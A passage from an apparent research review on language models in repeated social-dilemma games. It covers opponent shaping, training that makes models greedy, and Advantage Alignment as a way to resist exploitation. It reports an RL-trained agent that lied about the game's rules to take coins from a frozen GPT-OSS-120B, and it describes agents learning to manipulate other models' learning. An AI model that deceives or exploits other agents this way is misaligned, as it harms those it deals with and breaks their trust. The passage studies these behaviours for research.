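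Identifying a model's strategy from its moves is also risky. Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with four standard strategies and found that most games matched none of them exactly. In 94.6% of the cases where their method labelled a player as tit-for-tat, that strategy was only the closest match. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, whereas a reactive player responds only to its partner.

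A claim that a model is generous should therefore specify the prompt and payoffs as well as the model. We could test such a claim by having a partner cooperate for several rounds, defect once and then cooperate again, and by repeating this with different prompt layouts and payoff scales. The model's move right after the defection would show whether it forgives, and its later moves would show whether cooperation returns.

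None of these studies reports such a test or deliberately introduces errors into the moves, so they don't show whether a model would overlook an occasional mistake. They also don't show how larger commercial models respond to extortion, because the ZD programs played only against the small models in SODE.

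## Can a trained agent exploit a language model, and does reciprocity protect it?

An agent trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a language model. If the model's weights are frozen, the agent can find a weakness and keep using it. If the model is still learning, the agent can also influence what it learns. Frozen models that reciprocate have resisted exploitation by new learners well, but whether reciprocity would also protect a language model that is still learning is untested.

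### Shaping a model that is still learning

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players ran on gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, and chose each move by producing a single token. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which made defection less tempting than under the standard payoffs. As with M-FOS, the opponent was a naive learner that updated its weights after every game, here 20 rounds long. The shaper updated its weights only after each trial of five games, to raise its total payoff over all five.

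The opponent's prompt described the game and the last round. The shaper's prompt also gave the number of times each outcome had occurred since the trial began, which let the shaper indirectly track how the opponent was changing. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round over five random seeds, or ten for the pairs of naive learners in the cooperative variant. Those pairs also earned 1 each.

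| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the payoffs laid out as a table | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the moves listed in reverse order | 3.99 | 0.02 |
| Shaper that gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A zero-determinant extortioner could not match the shaper's 3.96. With these payoffs, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns 3.4 against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 1.8. For any χ, the extortioner earns less than 3.67 and its partner earns at least 1. The shaper's opponent earned only 0.1, although it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting.

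The two payoffs imply that in about 97% of rounds, the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated. Any constant defector would do as well against an unconditional cooperator. ShapeLLM's contribution was to turn a naive learner into something close to an unconditional cooperator. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its initially high rate of cooperation. It then held the rate steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it gradually. When the opponent started out less cooperative, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it.

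The opponent may have failed to escape because it had almost stopped defecting and so got little evidence of what defecting would earn. Garcia Segura and colleagues met the same problem when they listed the moves in reverse order. Both models then began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and some runs did not change until the researchers added a bonus for trying both moves. The final payoffs do not show how long the opponent would have kept cooperating if training had continued.

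The extra information in the shaper's prompt was not enough by itself. When one of two naive learners saw the counts for the current game, both still ended at 1. The shaper's settings also mattered. The researchers tuned them to each opponent and prompt, but kept the naive learner's settings the same throughout the prisoner's dilemma experiments. In the main experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the opponent's, and it updated once for every five updates by the opponent. The slower side came out ahead, as it did with the slowly evolving hosts and their microbes.

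Shaping need not be exploitative. In the last row of the table, mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff, and the shaper led the naive learner to cooperate and earn 2.86. A naive learner's outcome can therefore depend on its partner's incentives.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Language models can learn to defect without a shaper. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against itself, with standard payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B without naming the game. Training used a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that runs several games and reinforces moves that led to better results than the average of the other games. Every model began with an average payoff above 1 and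 ended near 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

The same happened in two games about dividing goods:

- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. The players make their claims at the same time, and if they claim too much, they receive items in proportion to their claims.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes a coin worth 10 to its holder and 1 to the other player. They exchange messages before making their claims, and both see the hands afterwards.

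In Trust-and-Split, both players do best over many rounds if they reveal their hands honestly and let the winning hand take all the coins, which gives each an average of 50. If both always claim all the coins, each gets five per round and averages 27.5. After ordinary training, the models usually told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

### Exploiting a fixed model

Piche and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to play Trust-and-Split, not the prisoner's dilemma, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger model's expense, and the gap then widened. The result is an average over three runs.

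The agent sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and GPT-OSS-120B would let it have them. In the exchange reproduced in the paper, the larger model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether the agent might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

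These targets could not update their weights, so the agent was not shaping their learning as ShapeLLM does. They could still respond to earlier rounds in the prompt, as could the frozen network that Weis and colleagues' new agent learned to extort. But the false claim about scissors exploited a mistake about the rules rather than a failure to retaliate. The experiment therefore does not show whether the same models would give in to extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, where players cannot send messages. It also does not show whether more reasoning would have protected them.

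An agent that learns to exploit one fixed model seems to keep some of that skill against others, at least in bargaining. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters obtained more than twice the surplus that leading general-purpose models did, and that its skill carried over to stronger counterparties that were not part of its training.

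### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* for small neural networks. Like LOLA, it accounts for how one player's behaviour affects the other's. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models, whereas Advantage Alignment only changes how much credit each move receives during training.

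A player's advantage in a round, A, is how much better its prospects are after the moves just made than they were on average before. It is positive if the round went better than expected and negative if it went worse. An ordinary learner, X, makes its move in round t more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A_X(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A_X(t) + βγ × A_Y(t) × [γA_X(t − 1) + γ²A_X(t − 2) + …],

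where β sets the weight of the new term and γ is the discount factor. The bracket adds up how well X has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. The factor in front of it, A_Y(t), measures whether the current round is good for Y.

Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that Y chooses a move more often the more it expects to earn from it. X's policy affects those expected earnings, so X can change what Y prefers to do. The product of the two factors gives four cases:

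| How X has been doing | Move that helps Y | Move that harms Y |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | X learns to make it more often | X learns to make it less often |
| Worse than expected | X learns to make it less often | X learns to make it more often |

Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that Y has just exploited X, that X's advantage in that round was −2, and that earlier rounds can be ignored. The bracket is then −1.8, and multiplying it by βγ gives −0.81. If X now defects and Y's advantage is −1.5, the new term adds about 1.2 to the credit for defecting. If X cooperates and Y's advantage is +1.5, the term subtracts about 1.2 from the credit for cooperating. X therefore learns to retaliate. If X's advantage in the last round had been positive, the new term would have the opposite sign in both cases, and X would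 learn to cooperate in return.

The pattern is close to tit-for-tat. A round usually goes well for X when X gets R or T and badly when it gets S or P, so the term favours cooperation after CC and DC and defection after CD and DD. Unlike naive learning, it therefore directly rewards a wider gap between p and q. The small networks that Duque and colleagues trained on 16-round games also learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

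The method has two mathematical weaknesses. Duque and colleagues prove that the new term vanishes when both players are already in equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so two constant defectors get no push towards cooperation. A large β can also reward a player for doing badly, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues saw agents lower their own advantages to increase the term, so they chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play.

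### What the trained models do

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this method. In half of its games, the model played against earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest version. The researchers also compared games that shared a random seed, so that luck with the hands or item values affected the estimated advantages less. They then removed one part of the method at a time, with three runs for each version:

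| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No games against earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

The Advantage Alignment term was the only part that had a large effect in all three games. Without it, the agent became greedy in every run, even when its opponents included earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the term reduced cooperation from nearly full to none.

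High payoffs between copies of a model do not show how it treats other partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with an unconditional cooperator and defected against a constant defector after losing the first round to it. In a ten-round game, losing only that round gives the trained model an average payoff of 0.9 per round and the defector 1.4. The table shows results from eight runs in the other two games, with the payoff of the first player named listed first in each pair.

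| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and the same | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy player and the same | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

The greedy players gained little from the trained models but a great deal from the cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained to raise the sum of both players' payoffs. They did very well together, earning 49.9 each, but a greedy partner could easily exploit them.

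With a trained model as partner, cooperators also scored higher than greedy players, by 102.7 to 86.5 in Split No-Comm and 37.1 to 30.0 in Trust-and-Split. But the trained models took advantage of the cooperators, most clearly in Split No-Comm. Part of this came from runs in which training had failed. Two of the eight runs became greedy in each of these games, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. If the failed runs played exactly like the greedy players in the table, the other six averaged about 131 to the cooperator's 114 in Split No-Comm, and about 43 to the cooperator's 44 in Trust-and-Split, where they would not have exploited it.

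Advantage Alignment also failed to transfer to another family of models. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and in all three runs the model eventually produced malformed answers. Other settings might have worked, but so far the only evidence that it succeeds with language models comes from Qwen-2.5.

A simpler approach is to tell a model to reciprocate. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, where copying the partner's last move is enough. It did not cooperate reliably in the two richer games, although the prompts defined cooperation and defection for each. To follow such instructions in Trust-and-Split, a model has to work out from the hands, messages and claims whether its partner was honest and fair.

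All three games have two players, which makes reciprocity easier. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* that two-player games are the setting where a player can tell who defected and punish that player. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) does give a version of the formula for larger groups, with one product added for each of the other players.

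### A new learner against a frozen reciprocator

The most direct way to test whether reciprocity protects a model is to freeze a reciprocating model and train a new agent to earn as much as possible from it. Piche and colleagues did this with their Advantage Alignment models, using the same ordinary training that had produced the agent that exploited GPT-OSS-120B. Over eight runs, the new agents failed to exploit the frozen models and learned to cooperate with them.

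The theory of fixed reciprocators predicts this, since a naive learner tends to cooperate when cooperation brings the highest reward. The trained models resisted exploitation and also made cooperation the better choice for the new learner. A frozen constant defector would have been just as hard to exploit, but it would have given the new learner no reason to cooperate.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Advantage Alignment models had trained extensively on the game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Familiarity with the rules could account for some of the difference. A fairer comparison would also include models that had trained as much without learning to reciprocate. The cooperators trained on summed payoffs come closest, and their results against greedy players suggest that familiarity alone would not have been enough. Piche and colleagues acknowledge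 that their tests give no guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and a better learner might find a weakness that these agents missed.

Morri and colleagues report a similar result for small networks. Their agent learns one policy that favours the other player and one that works against it, and switches between them depending on how it expects the other player to respond. When the researchers froze the agent, it led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. It could also do this while both sides were still learning.

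The experiments with language models and sequence models cover different combinations of target and opponent:

| Experiment | Target | Do the target's weights change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Naive learner | Yes, after every game | Exploited |
| Piche and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano | No | Exploited |
| Piche and colleagues | Advantage Alignment model | No | New learner cooperates |
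| Weis and colleagues | Network that adapts during a game | No | Extorted |

The evidence does not cover a reciprocating language model that keeps learning while a shaper plays against it. Freezing the model removes the updates that ShapeLLM exploits. If the frozen model plays strict tit-for-tat, the shaper can outscore it by at most the gain from one unanswered defection. But a model that keeps training only for its own payoff gets no direct reward for continuing to retaliate, and a patient shaper might train it to tolerate defection.

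Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, so far with small networks. Their agent changes its policy after every match according to a learned rule. A rule that earns a high average payoff could still be vulnerable to an opponent trained against it. The researchers therefore hold the rule fixed, train an exploiter against it, add the exploiter to the rule's training opponents and improve the rule again. They do this for six rounds. A similar procedure for language models would show whether a model that is still learning can keep reciprocating when an opponent is trained to exploit it.

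### Would mistakes undo the cooperation?

Neither the ShapeLLM experiments nor those of Piche and colleagues added implementation or perception errors, and no independent team appears to have repeated either set. Because the Advantage Alignment models resemble tit-for-tat, they might also share its difficulty in recovering from mistakes. In one game that Piche and colleagues show, a model answered a single defection with a single defection and then cooperated again. In another, from Split No-Comm, it defected for two rounds before cooperating again. In both games its partner had gone back to cooperating. Recovery would be harder between two copies of the model, because they would have to stop retaliating against each other.

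Ten-round games would hardly reveal the problem. Two strict tit-for-tat players who make the wrong move 1% of the time cooperate in about 95% of rounds in a ten-round game, but in only 71% in a hundred-round game. A model could therefore score close to 3 in these experiments and do much worse in a longer game with occasional mistakes. Training with errors might teach it to forgive, but a new exploiter would then have more to gain.
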